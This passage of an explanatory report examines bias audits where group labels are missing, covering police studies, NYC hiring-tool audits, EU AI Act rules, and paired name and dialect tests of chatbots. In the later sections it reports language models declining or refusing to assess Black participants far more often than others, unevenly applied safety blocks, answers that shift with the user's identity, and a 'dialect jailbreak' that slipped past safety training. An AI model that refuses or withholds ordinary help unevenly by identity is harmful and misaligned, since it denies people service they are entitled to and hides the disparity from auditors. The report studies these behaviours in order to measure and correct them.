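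Black civilians made up 56% of the people arrested. Their share of arrests was lower for officers who made more arrests, and it was about 49% for the top 1% of officers. Goncalves and colleagues took that figure as the Black share of all potential arrestees. On that estimate, a Black potential arrestee was about 30% more likely to be arrested than a non-Black one.

In the recorded arrests, officers used force against 2.85% of Black civilians and 2.3% of non-Black civilians, a gap of 0.55 percentage points. But if a group of Black potential arrestees produced 100 arrests, a non-Black group of the same size would produce only about 76. Multiplying 2.3% by 0.76 to adjust for this gives 1.75%, which doubles the gap to 1.1 points. With other definitions of the most active officers, and allowing for estimation error, the gap ranged from about 0.8 to 1.6 points. About 70% of the corrected gap remained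 after Goncalves and colleagues accounted for age, gender and type of offence.

The baseline still includes any discrimination that all officers practise. If even the most active officers arrested Black people in circumstances where they would have let others go, an unbiased baseline would be below 49%, and the correction would be too small.

Goncalves and colleagues avoided a Heckman model because it would estimate how much force officers would use if they arrested every potential arrestee, even though they arrest few of them. Using differences between officers as the *Z* in such a model would also require assuming that officers who arrest more people are no more or less likely to use force. Goncalves and colleagues' method allows the two to be related.

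### When the user decides who is missing

In the police research, an officer decides who appears in the data. Civilians whom officers don't stop experience no force, so the analyst can correct for their absence by recording a zero. In a deployment log, the user often decides, and the analyst can't assume a zero for missing users. A user who leaves the group question blank still gets a good or bad result, and someone who never applies for a job may lose a great deal or nothing.

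The direction of the error is also less certain when users conceal who they are. Under Knox and colleagues' assumptions, ignoring discriminatory stops always understates the effect of race on force. With concealment, the recorded gap can instead be too large, as it was when 60% of group B adapted their speech and withheld their label.

Copying the comparison between officers would be harder still. Each officer makes decisions about many people, but a user decides only whether to reveal their own identity, so no user corresponds to an officer who arrests everyone the others would. The operator could come closest by randomly assigning users to different ways of asking about group membership, then treating those who answered the version with the highest response rate as representative.

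That substitute would still exclude users who would not answer any version of the question. The police study could safely exclude people whom no officer would arrest, because they were never at risk of force during an arrest. But users who would never disclose their group still use the system, and it may serve them worst.

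## How hiring audits treat applicants with no recorded group

New York City's Local Law 144 has produced the largest public collection of bias audits with missing group labels. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have had it independently audited within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit. The summary must include the number of people the tool assessed whose sex or race is unknown, but the comparisons between groups exclude those people.

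### The required calculation

When a hiring tool decides who moves forward, New York City's rule requires auditors to calculate each group's selection rate, which is the number selected divided by the number assessed. They also calculate each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. They calculate both by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores instead, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the whole sample's median. They can omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

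In the rule's worked example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. A note adds that the tool assessed another 250 people of unknown sex or race, without giving their results. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio would fall to just under 0.80.

That figure matters because of the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has called it "merely a rule of thumb", and Local Law 144 does not impose it or any other threshold. The city's guidance for employers, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law does not require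 any action in response to an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official source, the 1978 federal guidelines. The federal personnel office removed them from its own regulations on July 31, 2026, though NT Lakis (2026) expects this to have limited practical effect on private employers. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to finish rescinding its part of the guidelines in November, effective January 2027, but had not yet issued a final rule. In July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending the workforce reports that New York City takes its race and sex categories from. These changes do not alter the calculation the city requires, but the city might eventually need its own list of categories.

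The guidance also prohibits employers from filling in missing labels with imputed or inferred data. An auditor therefore can't use multiple imputation, or guess race from surnames and addresses, to produce the required figures. If an employer doesn't collect demographic data, the auditor can use other employers' records or test data.

The ban on proxies avoids their errors, but dropping unlabelled applicants can also make the ratio wrong. The city describes its requirements as a minimum, so an auditor could publish a range of possible ratios beside the official one.

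### What 116 audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit under the law they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city kept no public register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, software vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one position.

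Of these audits, 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and several lacked it for well over half. One auditor still declared that tools had "passed" its standards in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

Even without allowing for missing data, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. In an earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues cite, Wright and colleagues found that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because a full audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and fourteen for the combinations), so a small share of low ratios can be spread over many audits.

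To see what the missing applicants could change, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds for each group in turn. Let *s* be the number of the group's known applicants whom the tool selected, *n* the number it assessed, and *x* the number of applicants with no label. If all *x* belonged to the group, its selection rate would lie between

*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

The lower limit applies if the tool rejected every unlabelled applicant, and the upper limit applies if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues then divided both limits by the highest selection rate reported for any group. In the city's example, with 250 people of unknown race, the ratio for Black applicants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

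The lower limit equals the reported ratio divided by 1 + *x*/*n*, so it depends on how many labels are missing relative to the size of the group. The example has 41 Native American applicants, and their ratio could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78. In the real audits, comparable groups often had so few members, if any, that a handful of missing labels could have produced almost any ratio. The 2% exemption also lets auditors leave these groups out.

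Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. Each of these ratios could be below 0.8, but the limit doesn't show that it probably is. They also may not all be able to fall below 0.8 together, because the limit for one ratio may assume that the unlabelled applicants are all Black, while the limit for another assumes that the same applicants are all Asian. The 70% also includes ratios that were already below 0.8 as published.

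They therefore tried the milder assumption that the unlabelled applicants had the same mix of groups as the labelled ones. The share with a lower limit below 0.8 then fell to 28%. This is still a worst case, because the lower limit is calculated as if the tool rejected the unlabelled applicants. In the city's example, about 38 of the 250 would be Black, and the lowest ratio would be 0.77 instead of 0.51.

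Both figures show that many published audits could not rule out a ratio below four fifths, but not how many tools had one. To find out, an auditor would need to know which groups the unlabelled applicants belonged to or, failing that, how the tool treated them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish selection rates for unlabelled applicants, which the law doesn't require, and use those rates to narrow the bounds.

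The audits had weaknesses besides missing labels. About 16% of the audit reports used test data, and some of these audits generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Audits of random scores avoid missing labels but provide no evidence about how the tool treats anyone. Other audits pooled several employers' records, so readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

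### PwC's audit of May 2026

The accounting firm PwC (2026) published an audit from which readers can work out some of the missing results. PwC supplied 95,715 records of applications made between June 2025 and early April 2026. The analysis excluded incomplete applications and those flagged for manual review. Multiracial applicants had the highest selection rate, at 86.22%, and Asian applicants had the lowest, at 70.27%. The impact ratio for Asian applicants was therefore about 0.815, which PwC gives as 0.81.

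It would take 781 more unselected Asian applications to push the ratio below 0.80. The Asian selection rate would then be 29,312 out of 42,496, or 68.98%, just under four fifths of the multiracial rate. The additions would increase the Asian total by less than 2%.

PwC says it left out applications marked "unknown" but does not say how many there were. Its table covers 87,026 applications by sex but only 83,358 by race, so at least 3,668 of the analysed applications had no recorded race. The breakdown by sex and race together covers 81,688 applications and has no row for multiracial women, who could add at most 1,435. This raises the minimum to 3,903 applications with a recorded sex but no recorded race.

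The same subtraction works for the selected applications. If the 1,435 were all women, PwC selected 3,184 of the 3,903 and rejected 719. The number rejected could be as high as 922 if many of the 1,435 had no recorded sex, but that is unlikely because sex was missing for only 235 of the 79,403 applications from the other racial groups.

So there were probably fewer than 781 rejected applications with a known sex and no recorded race. If all 719 were Asian, the ratio would be 0.801. It could still fall below 0.80 if some of the unlabelled applications PwC selected came from multiracial applicants, because that would raise the comparison rate. For example, if the unlabelled applications included 700 rejected Asian ones and 50 selected multiracial ones, the ratio would be 0.7999. Applications with neither sex nor race recorded could also lower the ratio, but they can't be counted from the table.

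Knowing the results of unlabelled applications makes a much larger difference for the other groups. The table below gives the lowest possible impact ratio for each group with the multiracial rate held at 86.22%. The third column uses the method of Gerchick and colleagues and assumes PwC rejected all 3,903 unlabelled applications. The last column uses the estimate that it rejected 719.

| Group | Impact ratio from PwC's counts | Lowest ratio if their results were unknown | Lowest ratio with 719 rejections |
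|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.815 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.931 | 0.587 | 0.840 |
| Black or African American | 0.965 | 0.605 | 0.870 |
| White | 0.999 | 0.862 | 0.971 |

A reader who knew only the number of unlabelled applications could not rule out a ratio below 0.6 for Hispanic applicants. If the reader also knew the results of those applications, the lowest possible ratio would be 0.84. PwC could have reported those results in one extra row, without learning anyone's race.

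The calculation tests how easily the published figure could change, but it is not evidence of bias. Unlabelled applications could just as easily raise the ratio, to about 0.84 if the 3,184 selected ones had all come from Asian applicants. Four fifths is only a rule of thumb, so a ratio of 0.801 means almost the same in practice as 0.799.

The figures also predate the tool's use. The audit finished on May 21, and PwC planned to introduce the tool no earlier than June 17. The records therefore can't show how applicants behave, or what they conceal, once they learn that an automated tool will assess them. PwC reserves the right to argue that its use of the tool falls outside the law.

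### Why applicants have no recorded race

Few applications in PwC's data were missing the applicant's sex, but many more were missing race. About 3,900 recorded only sex, and about 235 recorded only race. Applicants may have been more reluctant to state their race, but the form could also have asked the two questions in different places, offered "prefer not to say" for only one, or taken one answer from an older profile. A missing race is therefore not evidence of concealment by itself.

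An applicant's group may also be missing because the employer never asked for it. In an audit that pools data from several employers, one might ask every applicant for their race while another asks nobody. If the second employer also rejects more people, the applicants with no recorded race will have worse results even if none of them chose to withhold it.

There is little direct evidence on who leaves the question blank, or why. The research that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed on collecting demographic data in employment suggested that the unlabelled applicants were unlikely to have the same mix of groups as the labelled ones. This is a reason not to treat their 28% figure as the realistic one. But the published audits don't show which groups were over-represented among the unlabelled applicants, so an auditor can't use them to choose a better assumption.

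Research on whitened résumés doesn't settle the matter, because an applicant who hides racial cues on a résumé may still state their race on a form. Another applicant might list an ethnic society on their résumé but skip the question about race because they don't trust the employer to keep the answer separate from their application. The tool could then respond to their race while the auditor had no record of it.

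Employers could learn more by recording why each applicant's group is missing. A single "unknown" category combines applicants who were not asked, those who declined to answer, and those whose answers were lost in transfer.

The city requires employers to notify applicants who live there at least ten business days before using a tool, and to explain how to request an accommodation. Applicants who withdraw after reading the notice, or who are assessed by a different process as an accommodation, are missing from both the ratios and the count of unknowns.

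### How the city enforces the law

New York City relies largely on complaints to find violations, and its checks of published audits have missed likely problems. The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff found one instance of non-compliance in their review of 32 companies' audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential instances in the same audits.

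When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, operators misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached the department. Applicants would also struggle to spot some violations. They can tell when an employer gave no notice, but not when an audit omitted people like them. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints, written procedures and demonstrations of tools where appropriate.

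The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since called for a study and public report on how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. Unless the study also reaches rejected applicants and people who never applied, it will miss many of the people whose input an audit most needs.

### European permission to collect sensitive data

In the European Union, an auditor may first have to find out whether the law allows anyone to record applicants' race. EU data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which organisations may process only on limited grounds. Sex and age are not special categories, so a company can usually compare men with women more easily than ethnic groups.

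Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers are the companies that develop these systems or have them developed. The provision did not cover deployers, such as an employer that uses a vendor's hiring software.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader permission in a new Article 4a. The new article covers deployers of high-risk systems as well as providers, and it extends to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to the preamble, deployers' actions can also cause bias. For instance, an employer could set a cut-off score that excludes far more people from one ethnic group than the vendor's default would.

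Article 4a keeps strict conditions. An organisation may use the data only if it cannot detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must use strong security measures such as pseudonymisation, limit and document access, and record why it needed the data. It must not transmit the data to other parties or let them see it, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

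The first condition could lead companies to use invented applications, which don't require any real person's race. But such a test can't show what real applicants conceal, so an auditor studying concealment has a good argument that synthetic data are not enough. The auditor would still need to tie the study of users' behaviour to detecting and correcting bias in a system, which is the purpose the permission covers.

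The ban on sharing could make outside audits harder if regulators treat an auditor working for the company as another party. New York, by contrast, requires an independent auditor. Under the deletion rule, if a company deletes the labels after fixing a problem, a later auditor can't recheck the same applicants to see whether the fix worked for those who had first withheld their race.

| | New York City's Local Law 144 | Article 4a of the EU AI Act |
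|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Requires employers to have a tool audited each year | Permits organisations to process special categories for bias checks |
| Groups covered | Sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations | Any special category, such as ethnicity, health or religion |
| Guessed labels | Prohibited in the required audit | No separate prohibition |
| People with no label | Auditor counts them and leaves them out of the ratios | No rule |
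| Publication of results | Employer must publish a summary | No rule |

The permission was contentious partly because it lets more organisations hold data that people may want to keep from them. In January 2026, the National Law Review reported, the EU's data protection bodies recommended limiting the processing to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary" and applies the same safeguards to deployers as to providers.

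Article 4a does not require deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias. Another part of Article 10 does require this of providers of high-risk systems. Hiring software generally counts as high-risk, but the 2026 regulation postponed that requirement from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Its preamble indicates that the permission should apply earlier, so that providers can prepare.

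A European employer may therefore have a legal ground to ask for applicants' ethnicity before anyone has a duty to use the answers. Applicants can still decline, and a legal safeguard they have never heard of may do little to reassure those who fear discrimination. An employer that explains who will see the answers and when it will delete them could end up with fewer applicants in the unknown category than one that asks without explaining either.

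## Tests that vary the identity signals a model sees

An auditor can avoid the problem of missing labels by running paired tests on the system instead of studying its users. The auditor chooses the identity signal in each request, such as a name, so every result has a correct label without anyone having to disclose their race.

### How a paired test works

1. The auditor collects requests that resemble real ones and whose proper answer does not depend on who is asking.
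2. The auditor makes two copies of each request that differ only in the signal. One might begin "Hi, I'm Ashley" and the other "Hi, I'm Brian".
3. The auditor sends each copy in a fresh session, so that the system can't carry anything over from one to the other.
4. A person or program scores the replies, ideally without knowing which signal produced which reply.
5. The auditor averages the differences.

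If *Y*ᵢ(*a*) is the score for request *i* with signal *a*, and *Y*ᵢ(*b*) is the score with signal *b*, the estimated effect over *n* requests is

(1/*n*) Σ [*Y*ᵢ(*a*) − *Y*ᵢ(*b*)].

These tests send the same requests with male and female identity signals, so the two sets of responses can't differ because men and women ask about different things. Such differences in requests are a serious problem when comparing groups in a log.

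Chatbots often answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so a difference within one pair proves little. If a chatbot gets a question right 90% of the time whatever the name, one reply will be right and the other wrong in 18% of pairs by chance. The auditor has to check whether errors occur more often with one name than the other.

Each test measures the effect of one signal on one system for one set of requests. The auditor can't tell from the result how many users send that signal or what effect a different signal would have.

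### ChatGPT with the names changed

In 2024 OpenAI replayed 1.1 million prompts with different names attached. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes the study, which covered six language models and 66 tasks and used names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. ChatGPT may have a user's name because the user mentioned it or because the product stored it earlier, and it can use the name when composing a reply.

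OpenAI had another language model compare the replies and judge whether their differences reflected a harmful stereotype. If the model being tested answered a request for career advice by suggesting engineering to Brian and childcare to Ashley, the grader should flag the pair. Two bedtime stories with different but equally adventurous plots should pass. An automated grader can compare far more pairs than people could, and employees don't have to read private conversations to score them.

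The rate of harmful stereotypes was below 0.1% overall but higher in story writing. A story has many acceptable versions, so a name can probably influence its characters and plot more than it can influence, say, a unit conversion.

ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. If the 0.1% ceiling applied to all of those, then out of a million chats, 150,000 would include a name and fewer than 150 would contain a harmful difference caused by it. On this evidence, a user who hid their name from ChatGPT would have avoided a small risk. The calculation does not cover the other 850,000 chats, where the model could still respond to other hints about who was writing.

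### What a changed name leaves out

OpenAI removed prompts that implied the user's gender or race. This makes sense for a test that swaps names, because a man's name attached to a message about the writer's own pregnancy would confuse the comparison. But the filter also removed the conversations in which the user's identity was easiest to see. OpenAI acknowledges that swapping names misses differences in how groups write and what they write about.

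The prompts also came from people who were already using ChatGPT. Some may have changed their wording to suit it, as many speakers do for voice assistants. Suppose a chatbot answers questions in African American English badly, and every speaker of the dialect has learned to type in standard English. Replaying their questions under a typically Black name and a typically white name would show no gap, because the test would vary the name, which isn't causing the problem, and keep the standard English that conceals their dialect.

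The name test measures how much a name adds once the user has decided what to type, not the natural-behaviour gap. That is still useful to a developer who wants to know whether storing names is safe.

OpenAI still uses the method in a narrower form. Its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a document about the model's safety testing, describes conversations in which a user gives a name, the model greets them, and the user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." The test uses more than 600 prompts and compares only male and female names. The April card for GPT-5.5 also included this kind of test, which OpenAI calls a first-person fairness evaluation.

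OpenAI chose the 600 prompts because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had shown high rates of bias on them. It considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the score by ten to estimate the rate of bias in normal use. That conversion is rough and could become less accurate with each new model. The prompts are good for checking whether GPT-4o-mini's failures have gone away, but a new model might stereotype people on requests that GPT-4o-mini handled well.

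### Dialect without a stated race

People usually don't tell a chatbot their race, but they may reveal it in how they write. The best-known test of this is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024). According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), language models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but negative ones when only dialect implied it. The contrast was sharpest in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. In one task, the models read a criminal defendant's tweets and gave a harsher sentence if the tweets were in African American English.

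Writing in standard English might have protected those speakers, but removing a race label would not have, since the models gave more favourable judgements when the prompt included the label. However, the models were judging someone whose words appeared in the prompt, not helping a user. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the result is better evidence that a name test can miss a serious bias than that current chatbots have this one.

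Dialect doesn't affect every kind of answer. According to *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025), Kantharuban and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference between African American English and standardised English in recommendations of universities and places to live. Kantharuban and colleagues did find that recommendations followed racial stereotypes when users stated their race or gave other hints of it. A user who deleted the statement but left the other hints in could therefore still get stereotyped recommendations. Some users would want a recommendation that took their background into account, so a difference isn't automatically a harm.

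### Real conversations as the signal

Kearney and colleagues objected that most earlier tests covered only a few well-studied dialects and inserted them in unnatural ways. They instead used real conversations from the PRISM Alignment Dataset, which contains 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models, along with each person's gender, ethnicity, age, religion and other details.

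They placed each conversation before a new question, as though the same person had gone on to ask it. The questions were about medical symptoms, legal rights, US government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. Each had a yes-or-no or numerical answer, and the right answer did not depend on the asker's identity. A doctor checked this for the medical questions. Two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, answered each question after every conversation.

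Both models changed their answers with the user's ethnicity and gender in all five areas. In some areas, answers to Black and white users, or to women and men, differed significantly on more than half of the questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance if identity had no effect. The models recommended lower salaries to non-white applicants than to white applicants, and higher salaries to women than to men. Across the medical questions, Llama 3 was more likely to tell Black users than white users to seek care. Depending on the symptom, that could mean an unnecessary appointment or a useful warning, but the advice should not have depended on the user's ethnicity.

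These percentages measure how often answers changed, and most of the changes were small. On the yes-or-no questions, the average shifts by gender and ethnicity were roughly 0.1 or less on the log-odds scale. A shift of 0.1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 52.5%. Kearney and colleagues also selected the medical and legal questions each model was least certain about, where answers are easiest to change. A typical question would probably be less sensitive.

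Hiding a name or a label might remove one clue about these users, but the models had no separate profile and responded to the conversation itself. To conceal themselves, users would have to know what in their writing revealed their identity. The experiment can't show what that was, because the conversations differed in subject as well as style. Someone who had just asked about a church or a pension might have revealed as much through the topic as through the wording.

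Using real people's writing also makes group labels necessary again. Kearney and colleagues could compare ethnic groups only because participants had stated their ethnicity, and anyone who hid it would be missing from the comparison or placed in the wrong group. Participants also knew they were writing to a chatbot, so the conversations already include any adjustments they made for it. The study is therefore a reasonable test of how models respond to people as they present themselves, but a poor test of how models would respond to the same people's unguarded writing.

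### Saying it and sounding like it

Haq and Saldías tried to separate a stated identity from an implied one. They asked two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, to complete 2,219 unfinished sentences drawn from Wikipedia, on gender, race, religion and politics. Each request came in six versions. In three, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, the user gave no identity and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard American English.

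The two kinds of signal had opposite effects. When users stated that they were Black, the models refused more often, and their completions were less like the original Wikipedia text. When the instruction was in dialect, the models almost never refused, and their completions were slightly closer to the original than with standard English. Completions for dialect users were also more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion. Haq and Saldías call the effect a "dialect jailbreak" because the dialect seemed to get past the models' safety training.

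A Black user of these two models would therefore have received fewer refusals after deleting "I'm Black". Switching from dialect to standard English would have led to more refusals but less hostile text. Auditors who varied only the stated identity would conclude that the models withheld answers from Black users, while auditors who varied only the dialect would conclude that the models answered speakers of African American English more freely. None of the six versions combined the two signals, so the results can't be used to predict what happens to someone who writes in the dialect and also mentions being Black.

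The dialect prompts are the weak part of the design. The African American English version began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and only the instruction was in dialect, not the sentence to complete. The researchers drafted the wording with help from a language model and checked it against linguistic guidelines, but they caution that it signals dialect rather than reproducing natural speech. They also didn't include a casual version in standard English, so some of the drop in refusals could come from the friendly, informal tone rather than the dialect.

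### When the model declines to judge

Audits can easily miss refusals. Kearney and colleagues, for instance, compared only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", rescaled to add up to one. This is a sensible way to measure shifts between two answers, but it doesn't capture whether a model declines to answer. If refusals depend on identity, the audit can miss the largest difference in treatment.

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, October 2026) measured this with a guessing game. The model had to judge which of two urns someone was drawing from, one with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. It saw one chip, and then another participant reported the colour of a second chip that the model couldn't see. The reports were true 80% of the time, but the model wasn't told that. It had to estimate how reliable the participant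 was, on a scale where 1 means always right and 0.5 means no better than a coin toss.

A report scored at exactly 0.5 has no effect. Suppose the red urn is 80% red, the blue urn is 80% blue, and both are equally likely at the start. A report of red from someone who is right 80% of the time should raise the chance of the red urn from 50% to 68%. If the model scores that person at 0.5, the chance stays at 50%.

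The researchers ran 6,600 sessions in English on ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, including some models at two levels of reasoning effort. They changed only the description of the participant. Some sessions gave no description, some gave an irrelevant one such as being left-handed, and others gave a race or nationality, sometimes with a gender and a status.

In the starkest comparison, a model discarded the report in 77% of sessions when it came from a Black elementary-school boy, in 17% when the boy was white, and in 13% when the participant had no description. Declining to assess someone looks like a separate decision from trusting them a little less, because many of the models' answers were exactly 0.5 and almost none fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

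The table gives results for five of the ten configurations. "Trust when assessed" is the average score in sessions where the model did not decline, and the last column counts each declined session as 0.5.

| Model and reasoning effort | Declined, Black / white | Trust when assessed, Black / white | Overall trust gap, Black minus white |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% / 9% | 0.85 / 0.81 | −0.094 |
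| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% / 47% | 0.99 / 1.00 | +0.055 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 76% / 73% | 0.93 / 0.93 | −0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% / 29% | 0.78 / 0.76 | −0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% / 0% | 0.91 / 0.86 | +0.050 |

An auditor who looked only at Luna's completed assessments would conclude that it slightly favoured Black participants. The overall figures reverse that. If a model declines in a share *π* of sessions and gives an average score of *d* in the rest, its overall trust is

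(1 − *π*) × *d* + *π* × 0.5.

For Luna at high effort, this comes to 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white ones. Declining alone put Black participants 0.135 behind, but their higher scores in completed assessments offset part of that gap. For two male professors, the scores offset it completely. Luna declined to assess the Black professor 27% of the time and the white one 10% of the time, yet both averaged 0.77, so an audit of average trust would have found no difference between them.

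The favourable scores would be misleading if Luna had declined to assess the Black participants it would have scored least favourably, because those who remained would look better than the group as a whole. Arnold and colleagues checked this by calculating bounds, much like the worst-case ranges for missing labels. Assuming that a Black description never makes the model less likely to decline, Luna's preference for the Black participants it would have assessed under either description was between 0.010 and 0.092, which is small but probably real.

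The pattern does not hold for every model. Opus never declined anyone, Terra declined white participants more often than Black ones, and Haiku declined most people whatever their race. Claude Fable 5.1's safety layer blocked 54% of sessions before the model produced an answer, including 66% of those with a Black participant and 41% of those with a white one. An auditor who excluded these sessions as technical errors would miss that racial gap.

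The effect would matter a great deal in hiring, where a tool might decline to score some applicants. Suppose a tool receives applications from 200 Black and 200 white applicants, declines to score them at Luna's rates, and passes half of those it scores. It would score 108 Black applicants and pass 54, and score 182 white applicants and pass 91. Among completed assessments, the selection rates are equal and the impact ratio is 1. If the applicants it declined to score go no further, the selection rates among all applicants are 27% and 45.5%, and the impact ratio is 0.59.

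An urn game is very different from a hiring decision, and no employer has reported these rates. In the game, though, each report has a known value, so the researchers could calculate what the model lost by ignoring it. In a real application, an auditor would first have to decide how much a declined assessment harmed the applicant. The simplest safeguard is to publish the number of declined and blocked cases for each signal next to the results for completed cases.

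Leaving out the description would have protected some participants. But even a trivial description, such as being left-handed, made models more likely to decline, so race was only part of the cause. The user was also someone other than the participant, and people described to a model by a referee or caseworker can't withhold the details themselves.

### Words that trigger a refusal

The choice of signal can also affect what an auditor finds. Luna declined to assess an "Indigenous" participant in 67% of sessions, but only 3% of its explanations mentioned identity, compared with 65% of its explanations for declining to assess "Black" participants. In Spanish, the models' explanations mentioned identity in 70% of refusals for *afrodescendiente* and in none for *negro*, though both words describe a Black person. An auditor who searched the explanations for mentions of race would miss some of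 the groups the model most often declined to assess, and testing one word for each group might lead to a conclusion that applied only to that word.

Arnold and colleagues then tested fixes a developer might try. When they warned Luna, at low effort, that reports were not always accurate, refusals rose from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white participants, widening the gap from 21 percentage points to 35. Telling the model to treat the description as irrelevant made it decline between 63% and 93% of reports in every group, including people with no description.

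Giving the model feedback on its judgments worked better. Over twelve rounds with the same participant, the researchers scored the model's trust and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the racial gap was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations. But most systems rarely get such feedback. An employer may never learn whether a rejected applicant described their experience accurately. When the researchers scored Luna without revealing the truth, it declined almost everyone.

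### The dialect audit framework

Harvey and colleagues' framework lets auditors run paired dialect tests on chatbots that answer customers' questions. It measures quality of service, or how well a product works for the people using it, rather than what a model associates with a group. They demonstrated the framework in the Rufus audit.

An auditor takes questions that have checkable answers and writes a version of each in every dialect of interest. The auditor sends them to the chatbot, records whether each reply is correct, incorrect or a failure to answer, and then breaks the results down by grammatical feature. The Rufus audit used this breakdown to trace many of the errors to a missing "is". A developer can act on a finding like this more easily than on a single score for a whole dialect.

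Anyone who can send messages to the chatbot can use this method, so an outside researcher, a regulator or a group of users can run it without the company's permission or logs. Because the auditor writes new questions each time, the test can include follow-up questions and cover dialects for which no dataset exists.

The framework can't measure how often speakers use the linguistic features that lead to wrong answers. At the error rates Rufus had on product questions, a group that omits the verb in one question out of ten would get about 12% wrong answers, compared with about 38% if it omits the verb in half of them. Only a sample of real questions could show which figure is closer to the group's actual error rate.

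### Where test sentences should come from

Software that rewrites sentences into a dialect applies its rules more regularly than people do. Speakers use a dialect feature in some sentences and not others, and they vary it with the listener and the subject. A chatbot might therefore fail on rewritten text partly because the text is unnatural. The study of reward models by Mire and colleagues gives reason for this concern, since it found clear evidence of bias with rewritten prompts but mixed results with text written by people.

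To test a model with natural text, an auditor needs speech and writing from outside the system, including samples from people who don't use it. The system's own log isn't enough because users who adapt have already removed the features the auditor wants to test, and their successes with standard English would make the test too easy. The log also has nothing from people who gave up on the system.

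Suitable sources include recorded conversations between people who know each other, voice messages, and texts that the senders agree to share. These capture natural wording but contain few of the requests people make to an assistant. An auditor could instead give speakers a task and ask them to explain it to a friend. The task should be presented as a picture or a situation, because written instructions in standard English would lead speakers to use standard English themselves. For example, the auditor could show a speaker a photograph of a stained jacket and ask them to find out how to clean it.

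The auditor could then ask the same person to make the request to the assistant. Each speaker would supply a natural version and an adapted one, and the auditor could send both to the system to measure how much adapting their speech improves the result. For group B in the invented voice assistant example, errors would drop from 20% to 8%. Participants have to know which group they belong to for this comparison, but they tell the researchers, not the company whose product is being tested.

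Volunteers may still guard their speech in front of a researcher, particularly one from outside their community, so the "natural" recordings could already be partly adapted. Recruiting interviewers who speak the dialect and letting people record themselves at home should reduce this, but probably won't eliminate it. If the system works better on the standard dialect, any remaining adaptation would usually make the measured gap too small.

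Transcribed speech can be a poor test of a text chatbot, because some people who speak a dialect at home would type in standard English to anyone. Testing a shopping assistant on transcripts of their conversations at home would exaggerate the failures they face. For typed systems, messages to friends are a better model, and the auditor should say which setting the samples came from. Two auditors could test the same chatbot, one with text messages and the other with formal emails by the same people, and correctly report different gaps.

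## Measuring concealment without exposing the people who conceal

Users who hide their group from a company may also hide it from an auditor who asks them directly. Survey researchers have two ways of asking that let them estimate how many people conceal their group without any single answer revealing whether that person does.

### Randomised response

In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner argued that people would have less reason to evade a sensitive question if chance decided which question they answered and only they knew the result. Suppose an auditor asks users of a voice assistant to toss two coins in private. Those who get two heads answer yes or no to "I have never hidden my group from this company," and everyone else answers yes or no to "I have hidden my group from this company." The auditor sees each user's answer but doesn't know which statement it refers to.

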